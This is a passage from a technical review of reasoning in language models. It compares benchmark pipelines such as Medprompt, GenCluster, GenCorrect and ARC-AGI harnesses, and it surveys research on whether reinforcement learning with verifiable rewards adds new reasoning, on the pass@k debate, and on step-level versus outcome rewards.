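| Benchmark | GPT-4o, plain | GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt | o1-preview, plain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 84.4% | 90.2% | 96.0% |
| Japanese medical licensing exam, 2024 | 92.7% | 92.7% | 98.2% |
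| MedMCQA | 76.4% | 79.1% | 83.9% |
| Clinical knowledge (MMLU) | 89.1% | 95.8% | 93.6% |
| Professional medicine (MMLU) | 97.4% | 95.2% | 97.0% |

Medprompt scored higher than o1-preview only on clinical knowledge. On the Japanese exam, o1-preview led by 5.5 points. That result is the least likely to reflect memorised questions, because the exam took place after o1-preview's knowledge cut-off.

However, the underlying models differ, which can affect scores considerably. In the GPT-4o column, GPT-4o without a pipeline matched GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt on the Japanese exam and beat it on professional medicine. With Medprompt, GPT-4o reached about 92 per cent on MedQA, compared with 96 for o1-preview. This comparison is fairer than the one between o1-preview and GPT-4 Turbo with Medprompt, but OpenAI has not said how o1-preview's base model relates to GPT-4o, so the four-point gap can't all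 be credited to reinforcement learning.

Nori and colleagues also tested Medprompt's components separately on o1-preview. Adding five solved examples lowered its score on MedQA and made little difference or did harm on the other benchmarks. DeepSeek likewise advises against including examples in prompts for R1. A more detailed description of the task helped slightly. Majority voting with shuffled options helped on every benchmark, and so did a prompt that told the model to spend longer reasoning. The parts of Medprompt that showed the model how to reason were therefore no longer useful, but collecting several independent answers still helped.

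The choice between the two depends partly on cost. Plain o1-preview was cheaper and more accurate than Medprompt with GPT-4 Turbo. But on the 1,273 MedQA questions, GPT-4o scored about 88 per cent for $5 with examples in the prompt and 92 per cent for $50 with Medprompt. A vote among five o1-preview answers scored 96 per cent for $500. Flaws in MedQA may have limited the highest scores, since Google researchers had found wrong labels and ambiguous wording in some questions.

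### Telling a reasoning model to think step by step

The simplest designed structure is an instruction to reason. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting* (2025), Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton School compared the prompt "Think step by step" with a prompt to answer directly on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. They asked each question 25 times under each condition.

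The instruction made little difference to reasoning models' average scores, which rose by 2.9 per cent for o3-mini and 3.1 per cent for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Answers took 20 to 80 per cent longer, typically adding 10 to 20 seconds. Gemini 2.5 Flash also became less consistent, with a 13.1 per cent drop in the questions it got right all 25 times.

Models without reasoning training gained more, from 4.4 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, which was not statistically significant, to 13.5 per cent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Part of that gain probably comes from comparing against a prompt to answer directly, which stops many of these models from writing out some reasoning as they do by default. The benefit over an ordinary request is therefore likely to be smaller.

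This is good evidence that a generic instruction to reason adds little to a model that reasons anyway. It is much weaker evidence about elaborate pipelines, because the instruction doesn't split the question, add a search or check anything.

### GenCluster: the same recipe around a reasoning model

After OpenAI stopped using o1-ioi's pipeline, researchers at NVIDIA built a similar one, GenCluster, around gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, and tested it on the 2025 olympiad. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes the pipeline, which keeps the separate prompts for subtasks and the clustering by output, and adds a tournament to rank the clusters.

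The model wrote 5,000 programs for each subtask, and the pipeline clustered them using 100 test inputs. It chose the program with the longest chain of thought to represent each cluster. A language model then compared each representative with ten randomly chosen opponents, reading both programs and picking the better one each time. The pipeline submitted programs from the clusters whose representatives won most often.

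Samadi and colleagues compared this with simpler ways of choosing from the same 5,000 programs.

| How the pipeline chose its submissions | IOI 2025 score |
|---|---|
| At random | 300.10 |
| Longest chain of thought | 277.36 |
| Largest clusters | 299.87 |
| Clusters whose outputs were most common | 314.22 |
| Tournament, random representatives | 406.49 |
| Tournament, representatives with the longest chain of thought | 446.75 |

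The best version scored enough points for a gold medal. Every row uses the same model and the same programs, so the gap of almost 147 points between the first and last rows comes entirely from selection. The pipeline was therefore still useful for a model trained on outcomes to reason. Without it, the model would have missed those points despite having already written the programs that earned them.

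Majority voting, which works well on school mathematics, was barely better than chance here because most programs for such hard problems are wrong. Choosing the programs with the longest chains of thought did worse than random selection, even though OpenAI had used almost the same rule for o3. OpenAI gave no score for random picks from o3's programs, so outsiders cannot tell whether its rule helped.

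The score of 446.75 comes from a single run, which used about 7.3 billion tokens to write the programs and about the same number for the tournament. OpenAI reported a score of 533.29 on the same contest but did not disclose how its system worked.

### GenCorrect: feedback instead of subtasks

The following year, many of the same researchers replaced much of that design. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) introduced GenCorrect, which lets the model learn from the contest's marking during the contest.

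1. The model receives the whole problem and writes up to 200 programs.
2. The pipeline picks up to ten programs that differ as much as possible to serve as the centres of clusters. If sim(c, z) is the similarity of two programs, it repeatedly adds the program c with the largest value of min [1 − sim(c, z)], where the minimum is over the programs z it has already picked. It then takes the most promising program from each cluster.
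3. It submits those ten, and the contest's grader returns a score for each subtask.
4. The next prompt includes the best score so far on each subtask and three earlier programs. The pipeline chooses these to preserve what already works, address what doesn't, and keep the next attempts varied.

Five rounds of ten submissions use up the 50 allowed. The prompt includes every subtask, and the model decides which to work on, whereas the o1-ioi and GenCluster teams split the work by subtask themselves. GenCluster generates 5,000 programs for each of 39 subtasks, or 195,000 for the contest, while GenCorrect generates at most 6,000. The two systems used different models, so some of the reduction may come from better models, but a gold medal clearly did not require a split designed by people.

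Ficek and colleagues reported results for each stage separately for a small model, Nemotron-3-Nano-CC, which uses 3 billion of its 30 billion weights per token. On IOI 2025, the original model averaged 130 points with a single program per problem. Supervised learning on 1.2 million chains of thought from a DeepSeek model raised the score to 280, and reinforcement learning on final results raised it to 291. GenCorrect then raised it to 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3.

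The last step adds 177 points, but much of that comes from submitting 50 programs instead of one. The first round, with ten submissions and no feedback, scored 360.6. The later rounds added 107.6 points, which is the best estimate of the combined effect of feedback and the extra attempts.

A much larger model, Nemotron-3-Ultra-CC, gained more from the later rounds, with its score rising from 343.9 to 502.0. Its lead over the small model grew from about 13 points with a single program to 34 after five rounds. This result counts against the idea that pipelines only compensate for weak models.

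NVIDIA also trained the models for their roles in the pipeline. The training data included examples in which the DeepSeek model received an earlier solution and improved it. Because NVIDIA designed the training and the pipeline to work together, their effects are difficult to separate.

The team ran the large model during the 2026 olympiad under the same time, internet and submission limits as the contestants. It scored 535.4, while the best human contestant scored 498.27. The olympiad did not supervise the run or count it in the rankings. NVIDIA used up to 760 graphics processors, so the model and the contestants did not have equal resources.

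For the live run, NVIDIA stored the model's weights less precisely, accepting worse individual attempts so that it could generate more of them. On IOI 2025, this had reduced the score for a single program from 59.4 to 52.8 per cent of the available points but made the model generate text 3.7 times as fast. NVIDIA also added a more elaborate final round, which produced 1,000 programs per problem and used generated tests to select among them. In five runs after the contest, the ordinary version of GenCorrect averaged 521.72 and ranged from 495.0 to 545.8. The live score falls inside that range, so the elaborate final round may have made no difference.

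### Many attempts at ARC-AGI-2

Programming contests suit pipelines because a computer can run the candidate programs. Candidates are harder to check on ARC-AGI-2. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Several rules often fit the examples, and the solver gets two guesses with no way to confirm which rule is right for the new grid.

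Land (2026), an independent researcher, described his pipeline in *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*. The pipeline collects up to 29 attempts from the reasoning models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5. Some attempts start from the grids as text, some start from an image, and others produce a program to carry out the transformation. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the attempts, including the reasoning, and each picks a first and second choice. The pipeline gives two points to a first choice and one to a second, and submits the two grids with the most points.

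Land's pipeline solved 72.9 per cent of a set of unpublished tasks from ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark. The best single model, GPT-5.2 Pro, had solved 54.2 per cent. Ordinary GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting solved 52.9 per cent at $1.90 a task. The pipeline scored 20 percentage points higher than that but cost $38.99 a task, about 20 times as much.

Land could study the public tasks in more detail. The pipeline solved 128 of their 167 test grids. A majority vote over the same attempts would have solved about 120. The three judges added seven, and combining parts of different attempts added one. In one case, 12 attempts agreed on one wrong answer and eight on another, and the judges still found the only right one. But on 17 grids, they missed a right answer that at least one attempt had found.

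Land also recorded what hadn't worked, which few descriptions of pipelines do. One discarded design used three calls in sequence to identify the objects in the grids, identify the transformation, and solve the task. Notes from the earlier calls, whether long or short, confused the later ones, and the attempts became more alike. Prompts that named reasoning steps or suggested looking for symmetry also made results worse on the hardest tasks. Land thought the models spent effort following the instructions, and he ended up with a short prompt that left the method open.

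These negative results come from his experience during development. He did not run a controlled comparison with equal computation, and each of his main scores comes from a single run because one pass through the public tasks cost about $2,400. He also noticed that many unsolved tasks seemed to need a long series of dependent steps, and thought a better form of splitting might help there.

ARC Prize announced Land's score on 3 February 2026. Within days, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, an updated version of the company's Deep Think mode reached 84.6 per cent, also verified by ARC Prize. Deep Think had outscored Land's pipeline, but the score alone doesn't show how much came from training and how much from any procedure that Google runs behind the product. Deep Think is also expensive, and an earlier preview had cost $77.16 a task while solving only 45.1 per cent. Land expected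 newer models to narrow the gap, and his pipeline to score higher too if someone rebuilt it around them.

### One model on two harnesses

A harness is the program that connects a model to a test. It gives the model the problem and carries out the model's actions. Harnesses matter a great deal on ARC-AGI-3, a set of small games without instructions. A model has to explore each game, work out the goal and reach it, and its score depends partly on how many actions it needs compared with people.

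OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explains why the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol had done badly. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long history so that the model can continue from the summary. The score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

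In September, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's newer model, GPT-6 Astra, with two harnesses. ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the model's private reasoning and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores on the unpublished games at six levels of reasoning effort.

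| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best run on the Provider Adapter harness also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best run on the Standard harness. Astra did far better on the Provider Adapter harness with reasoning effort set to none than on the Standard harness at maximum effort.

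Some reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. The Next Web, in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that these scores came from different harnesses and that it had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, the improvement was still very large, from 7.8 to 62.7 per cent.

The other 37 points should not be credited to designed reasoning, because neither harness tells the model how to explore a game, divides the game into parts or chooses among several attempts. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning retained and long histories summarised. The Provider Adapter reproduces these conditions, which the Standard harness removes. ARC Prize still uses the Standard harness to compare developers, and believes that a future general intelligence should be able to manage with it. Either harness is a reasonable choice,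 but the gap between the scores mostly measures how much the model loses without its usual memory.

### Replacement, or absorption and new structure

Outcome training has replaced some designed structure, but not all of it. Worked examples and instructions to think step by step add little to a reasoning model, but GenCluster, GenCorrect and Land's system all used reasoning models and improved on them by a wide margin.

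Models learn some kinds of structure during training, and developers then build other kinds around the stronger models. The structure that lost its value mostly specified how to carry out a single attempt, such as how to lay out the reasoning, which examples to follow and which part of the problem to tackle first. Most of the structure that still helps manages whole attempts by generating many of them, choosing among them, passing on scores from an outside grader or preserving what the model has learned over a long task. A plausible reason for the difference is that a model can learn to check its work in a chain of thought, but it can't learn in advance how a grader will score a new program.

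The evidence for absorption is only suggestive. The best example is o3 testing a fast program against a slow one, which OpenAI illustrated without measuring how much it contributed to the score. GenCorrect let the model choose the subtasks but never tested the same model with subtasks split up by hand. Published pipelines are also a biased sample, because researchers rarely write up the ones that add nothing.

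It is also uncertain whether the remaining structure will lose its value in turn. Land expected the advantage of any fixed pipeline to shrink as models improve, and the Deep Think result fits that expectation. NVIDIA's result is evidence against it, since the larger model gained more from GenCorrect than the small one did. To settle the question, researchers would need to run the same pipeline on several generations of models and compare each with the plain model at equal compute.

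Models have also begun to write such programs for themselves. ARC Prize ran Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and execute code while it played. Astra built tools for each game, including search algorithms, planners and programs that kept track of the board. In a maze with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to find a route, then added one for combat and another to predict where the patrols would go. Like tree of thoughts, these programs split a problem into parts and search for a solution, but Astra wrote them and chose the parts itself.

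## Where the learned reasoning structure comes from

Reasoning models split problems into parts, check intermediate results and give up on failing approaches, although nobody programmed those procedures. Outcome training may have produced these habits, or it may have strengthened habits the model had already learned from human writing. If training produced them, a new way of structuring reasoning outperformed the human ones. If it strengthened existing habits, people still supplied them and only stopped deciding when the model should use each one.

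### Pass@k

Researchers usually approach this by asking whether the base model, meaning the model before reinforcement learning, could already solve the problems that the trained model solves. One attempt per problem is a poor test, since a base model may find a solution only once in fifty tries. They therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled solutions is right. If each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others, then

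pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds 2 per cent of the time has a pass@1 of 2 per cent, a pass@16 of 28 per cent and a pass@256 of about 99 per cent. Researchers don't know the true success rate, so they draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that k samples chosen at random from the n include at least one correct answer. This chance is 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 2 correct answers among 10 samples, the estimate of pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or 53 per cent.

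Pass@k measures how often at least one of k samples is correct. This may be far higher than the model's accuracy in use, where something else has to pick out the correct sample. For example, when GPT-4 generated a hundred reasoning chains for the Game of 24, they often included a correct answer that a majority vote failed to pick.

Training can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k at the same time. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2 per cent of the time. After training, it solves the first problem 90 per cent of the time and never solves the second. Its average pass@1 rises from 2 to 45 per cent, but its average pass@256 falls from 99 to 50 per cent.

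### Base models with many attempts

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in real models in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Qwen and Llama base models with versions that developers had trained on automatically checked answers (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR). The trained versions did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models caught up and usually passed them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems than its trained version with 128 attempts each.

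Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model themselves and followed it over time. The table shows its results on 821 olympiad-level problems that they kept out of training.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that the base models already contained every reasoning path the trained models used, and that training had made the successful paths more likely but left the models unable to produce some others.

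This is plausible because GRPO can only reinforce solutions the model already produces occasionally. AlphaGo Zero could start from random moves and still win some games against itself, but random text almost never solves a mathematics problem. Reinforcement learning on a language model therefore has to start from what the model learned in pretraining, and most departures from that produce nonsense and earn no reward.

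The base models' advantage was less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. On 500 problems from the easier MATH benchmark, all six reinforcement learning algorithms that Yue and colleagues tried gave a slightly higher pass@256 than the base model (96.4 to 97.4 per cent, against 96.2). Their largest models had 32 billion weights, compared with 671 billion for R1-Zero, and they left open whether a model trained for much longer or at a much larger scale would overtake its base model.

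By contrast, a 7-billion-weight Qwen model trained on solutions from R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every number of attempts. This fits DeepSeek's finding that small models gained more from copying a large model's solutions than from their own trial and error.

### Lucky guesses

A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, and a large k in pass@k gives it many chances to do so. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that picked numbers at random would have a pass@1024 of about 64 per cent.

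In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts a sample only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. They compared a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version rewarded for correct final answers, and used a smaller DeepSeek model to judge the reasoning. The trained version scored higher on this measure at every k up to 1,024.

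They also gave a mathematical argument for why grading only the answers should improve the reasoning. Let α be the chance that a correct chain of thought ends in the right answer, β the chance that a flawed one does, and q the share of the model's chains that are correct. With a large group of samples, the average GRPO advantage is (1 − q)(α − β)/σ for a correct chain and −q(α − β)/σ for a flawed one, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If q is 0.3, α is 0.9 and β is 0.2, the advantages are about +1.00 and −0.43. Correct reasoning therefore becomes more common whenever it leads to right answers more often than flawed reasoning does. The argument does not establish whether the correct chains are new, because it applies equally to a base model that rarely produces them and a trained model that often does.

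Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On GSM8K, the base model solved each of 25 problems in less than 5 per cent of its attempts, and for 24 of them at least one solution had valid reasoning. On a set of AIME problems that excluded easily guessed ones, at least one solution had valid reasoning for five of the six hardest problems they could classify. Base models also caught up on programming problems, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Lucky guesses therefore can't explain the whole effect, although these hand checks covered few problems. Wen and colleagues' result depends on a model that judges the reasoning. They checked some of its judgements by hand, but it may rate the style of a reasoning model more highly than that of a base model.

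Part of the disagreement is about what counts as being "in" the base model. A language model gives every possible text some nonzero probability, so in the strictest sense training never adds a solution. But most people would call an ability new if training raised the chance of a solution from one in a billion to one in two. It is more useful to ask how many attempts the base model needs to produce a solution.

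### Longer training

Another reply is that the experiments stopped too early. NVIDIA's ProRL is a recipe for running reinforcement learning much longer and on more kinds of problem. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), an NVIDIA report on a model from the same series, says the main obstacle is that the model's samples become more alike as training continues, which leaves GRPO less to compare. NVIDIA loosened GRPO's upper limit on each update, skipped questions that the model always got right or always got wrong, and kept the penalty for moving away from a reference copy. Whenever progress stalled, it replaced that copy with a recent version of the model.

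NVIDIA started with a model that had 1.5 billion weights and had already been trained on R1's solutions. It trained the model further on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction-following, over eight successive runs and roughly 16,000 processor-hours. The model's single-attempt scores rose by an average of 14.7 per cent in mathematics and 54.8 per cent on logic puzzles. Those gains don't show whether the further training enabled it to solve problems that the starting model never could.

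Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), some of whom work at NVIDIA, tested that directly in *The Invisible Leash?*. They gave ProRL models and their starting model up to 16,384 attempts per question, depending on the benchmark, and recorded which questions each solved at least once. Of 3,404 questions, the second version of the ProRL model and the starting model both solved 2,388, and neither solved 793. The ProRL model solved 48 questions that the starting model didn't, but failed 175 that the starting model solved.

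The gains were real on some tasks. On three kinds of puzzle, including colouring a network of 20 points, the first ProRL version kept its lead over the starting model up to the largest number of attempts tested. On another set of network-colouring problems, it solved 96 per cent at the first attempt and the starting model solved 12 per cent, but both reached 100 per cent with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, it led by 28 per cent to 4 per cent with one attempt but trailed by 30 per cent to 40 per cent with 1,024.

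Some of the losses are hard to interpret. With 8,192 attempts on the 2024 AIME, the starting model solved 93.3 per cent of problems and the first ProRL version solved 83.3 per cent, but with that many attempts even random numbers would match nearly every answer. The puzzles and programming problems are better evidence, and outside mathematics Wu and colleagues also found more questions lost (113) than gained (39). The starting model had already learned from R1, so the comparison measures what more reinforcement learning adds to a reasoning model. It is weak evidence of what R1-Zero's training added to its base.

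*The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) offers a way to reconcile the results. It proposes that early training concentrates on solutions that already work, which narrows what the model can solve, and that prolonged training explores more widely and expands it. The published curves don't clearly follow that order. In Yue and colleagues' experiment, pass@256 fell throughout, though their run may have been too short to reach the second phase. Wu and colleagues saw the reverse on two benchmarks, where the model could solve more problems midway through training than at the start, and fewer at the end.

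### Habits that the model had before training

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, looked at how models reason as well as what they solve. They used Countdown, a number game like the Game of 24 with a different target each time. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, for example, a player can write (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. A language model read the solutions and counted four habits:

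- *Verification* is checking a result, such as noticing that 8 × 35 = 280 is too high.
- *Backtracking* is dropping an approach that isn't working and trying another.
- *Subgoal setting* is choosing an intermediate result to aim for on the way to the target. It is the habit closest to decomposition.
- *Backward chaining* is starting from the target and asking what would produce it.

Two models with 3 billion weights, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, went through the same 250 steps of reinforcement learning. Both started with similarly low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60 per cent and Llama at about 30. Before training, Qwen showed all four habits much more often than Llama did, and its rapid improvement coincided with an increase in verification and backtracking. Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit only if it appears in some successful attempts, and these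 habits rarely appeared in Llama's attempts.

To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write a small set of Countdown solutions using particular habits. They trained Llama on these solutions, then repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama improved about as much as Qwen. It did equally well when every example showed the habits but reached a wrong answer. When the examples contained only filler text of the same length, it stayed at 30 to 35 per cent, so the extra length alone did not help.

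A second experiment used more general text. Gandhi and colleagues selected mathematical web pages in which the habits appeared, had a model rewrite them as questions with worked reasoning, and continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of the rewritten text. After reinforcement learning, this Llama also matched Qwen, while a Llama trained on similar pages without the habits improved little. The habits were uncommon even in collections of mathematical text, which may be why some base models learn them and others don't.

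These interventions are good evidence that, in small models playing Countdown, outcome training depended on habits the models already had. They also show that training selects among those habits. When the examples contained all four, reinforcement learning strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened subgoal setting and backward chaining. But when the examples contained only subgoal setting and backtracking, the model kept using both. Countdown rewards rapid trial and error, so the decline in subgoal setting is weak evidence of how useful subgoals are on longer problems.

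### Models whose pretraining is fully known

Nobody outside the developers knows exactly what data Qwen or Llama was pretrained on, which makes it hard to say what reinforcement learning added. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by training small models from scratch. (This is Xiang Yue, who did not work on Yang Yue's pass@k study.) The models had 100 million weights and were trained only on arithmetic word problems generated by a program. The program controlled the number of operations each problem needed and its subject, such as animals in a zoo or teachers in a school. It could also check every step, so a solution counted only if both the reasoning and the answer were right.

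In the first experiment, pretraining covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. The researchers then applied GRPO to problems from one of four difficulty ranges and measured pass@128.

1. On problems with 2 to 10 operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range it used. It made the model more reliable at what it could already do.
2. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model occasionally solved, raised pass@128 on that range.
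3. The same training also raised pass@128 on problems with 15 to 20 operations, where the base model had almost always failed. The largest gain from well-chosen training problems was 42 percentage points.
4. Training on problems that were much too easy or much too hard did not bring the same improvement.

This may explain why earlier studies disagreed. School and competition mathematics is common in pretraining data, so reinforcement learning on it mostly sharpens skills the model already has. Reinforcement learning can extend those skills on less familiar tasks if the training problems are just beyond what the model does reliably.

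A second experiment tested how much pretraining exposure to a setting the model needs for reinforcement learning to work there. Pretraining included problems of up to 20 operations in one setting but only two-operation problems in another. When the second setting made up 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data or less, reinforcement learning did not transfer the model's skills to it. With 1 per cent, the model learned to solve 20-operation problems in that setting. On the harder problems, its correct solutions also had structures less like those from the first setting, so it was doing more than reusing old solutions with the nouns changed.

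The researchers then divided a fixed amount of computation between reinforcement learning and mid-training, a stage that continues pretraining on text closer to the final task. Combining the two beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8 per cent on the hardest problems. Zhang and colleagues suggest that mid-training may be one reason Qwen models respond better to reinforcement learning than Llama models.

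This is the clearest evidence that outcome training can produce combinations the base model couldn't reach, and that the model must already have the parts. But the pretraining data consisted entirely of tidy solutions to one family of problems, and the models were thousands of times smaller than R1-Zero. The thresholds, such as 1 per cent, are unlikely to carry over to large models.

Later work has not settled the dispute. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a small Qwen model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts, and on average it was right 23.5 per cent of the time. In another run, the study found that most of the early improvement came from learning the answer format. Another 2,000 steps of training after the apparent plateau raised accuracy under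 lenient marking from 30.0 to 40.8 per cent, which the study describes as a modest gain in reasoning. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can take reasoning beyond the base model's capacity.

### DeepSeek's hypothesis

DeepSeek had suspected that human reasoning patterns would limit exploration. *DeepSeek-R1* overstates R1-Zero's freedom from them when it describes the model's exploration as "independent of human priors", because the base model had learned from web pages and e-books with a great deal of mathematics and code. In an appendix, DeepSeek says this material included a significant volume of reasoning traces, which let the base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to identify and improve. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have learned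 part of its reasoning from them.

A weaker version of the hypothesis is more plausible. Even if the habits come from human text, a designer who requires one way of reasoning may choose badly. The drop in R1's mathematics scores after its cold-start stage fits this. So does the decline of subgoal setting in Countdown, since a program that forced the model to set subgoals would have kept a habit that the model dropped during training. But Llama's results suggest that human examples don't always limit a model. Llama explored very little until Gandhi and colleagues gave it examples of habits they had chosen, and those examples made the later training work.

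The evidence therefore suggests that the shift counts against reasoning procedures that people fix in advance, and much less against the ways of reasoning that people had written down. Outcome training kept many of those ways of reasoning and selected among them by results. It can also change their form. Early in training on Countdown, Qwen wrote out its checks in words, such as that a result was too high. Later it dropped the comments and tried one combination after another until it reached the target.

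## Whether step-level rewards still help

GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, even when the answer runs to thousands of words. One score for the whole answer does not show which steps led to success and which were detours. This is the credit assignment problem, and step rewards are one response to it.

Outcome training relies on averaging over many sampled answers, but the model learns nothing from a problem when every answer is wrong. In *VeriGate*, Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model got every sampled answer wrong on 41.7 per cent of the MATH problems and on 79.2 per cent of a harder collection, DAPO-MATH. One pass of GRPO training reduced these figures only to 39.3 and 77.5 per cent.

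### When final marks are enough in theory

In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie proved that under certain conditions a final reward contains nearly as much information as step rewards do. The result bears on whether a final reward contains enough information to teach a model good steps. Their learner has a fixed collection of solutions written by one model and has to predict how well a different model would score. It sees the reward for each step under process supervision and only the total under outcome supervision.

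The theorem assumes coverage, which means any step the new model is likely to take must also appear reasonably often in the collection. The coverage number C is the largest value, over all situations and steps, of the probability that the new model reaches the situation and takes the step, divided by the same probability for the old model.

Suppose a task has ten steps with two options each, and earlier choices don't affect later situations. The old model chooses at random and the new one always takes the first option. At every step, the ratio of their probabilities for that option is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, so C is 2. But the old model follows the new model's complete path only once in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 attempts on average. Jia and colleagues showed that coverage of the separate steps is enough for learning from outcomes. Researchers had generally believed that such learning needs coverage of complete paths,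 which becomes exponentially harder as solutions get longer.

Their method looks for a function that assigns a reward to each step so that the sums match the recorded totals as closely as possible. The learner then treats these rewards as if someone had supplied them. With n solutions of H steps each, the error in the new model's predicted score is, apart from a constant factor, at most

H^(3/2) × √(C log(|R| / δ) / n),

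where |R| is the number of reward functions under consideration and δ is the chance that the bound fails. If solutions become twice as long and C stays the same, eight times as many of them are enough to keep the bound where it was. Step labels could therefore still save a lot of data, but the saving is polynomial in the number of steps, not exponential.

The fitted function could overrate an early step and underrate a later one by the same amount, leaving the total correct. These errors can go undetected only if the two steps always occur together. When many paths pass through the same situation, the early step also appears with other later steps, so the errors no longer cancel in every total.

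This is a problem for language models, because the situation is normally all the text so far, so two solutions that begin differently can never reach the same situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that coverage of steps then essentially becomes coverage of complete paths. Their theorem still holds, but both it and the standard guarantees for learning from step rewards depend on the same coverage number, which can be so large that neither is useful in practice. Treating differently worded versions of the same mathematical claim as one situation would solve this by letting different solutions reach the same situation, but the theorem does not show that a language model learns to do so.

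The paper's other main result concerns step rewards computed from outcomes. For any model μ, let V be its chance of finishing a partial solution correctly, and let Q be its chance after one particular next step. The step's advantage, A = Q − V, is how much it changes the chance of success. If the chance is 0.4 at the start and then 0.7, 0.5 and 1 after three steps, the advantages are +0.3, −0.2 and +0.5. They add up to 0.6, which is the final mark of 1 minus the starting chance of 0.4.

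The same cancellation happens on every path, so a model that maximises the sum of exact advantages also maximises the final mark, even if μ is a weak model. This does not hold for Q, which Math-Shepherd's labels estimate, and Jia and colleagues proved that rewarding Q can produce a worse model. One reason is that extra steps in promising positions can raise a solution's total Q without making it more likely to end well.

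Advantages credit a step only for its effect on the outcome. In the school-bus problem, the false line 12 × 25 = 290 hardly changes the chance of answering four, so its advantage is close to zero. These rewards may speed up learning, but they do almost nothing to discourage trace errors that don't harm the answer.

### The critical horizon

Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, reached a less encouraging result by treating a chain of reasoning like a production line. When a silicon wafer fails its final test, any of a hundred earlier stages may have ruined it, and each later stage makes the cause harder to trace. In reasoning, later steps can correct an early mistake or spoil a good start, so the results of good and bad starts become more similar as more steps follow.

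Let η be the largest share of the statistical difference between a good and a bad step that can survive one further step. In a simple model, a solution is either on track or off track, and each further step switches it with probability p. Then η = (1 − 2p)². If p is 5 per cent, η is 0.81, and at most about 1.5 per cent of the original difference remains after 20 steps.

Emadi proved that telling a good step from a bad one, k steps before the end, takes at least

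n = (1 − ε)² / (ηᵏ Δ²)

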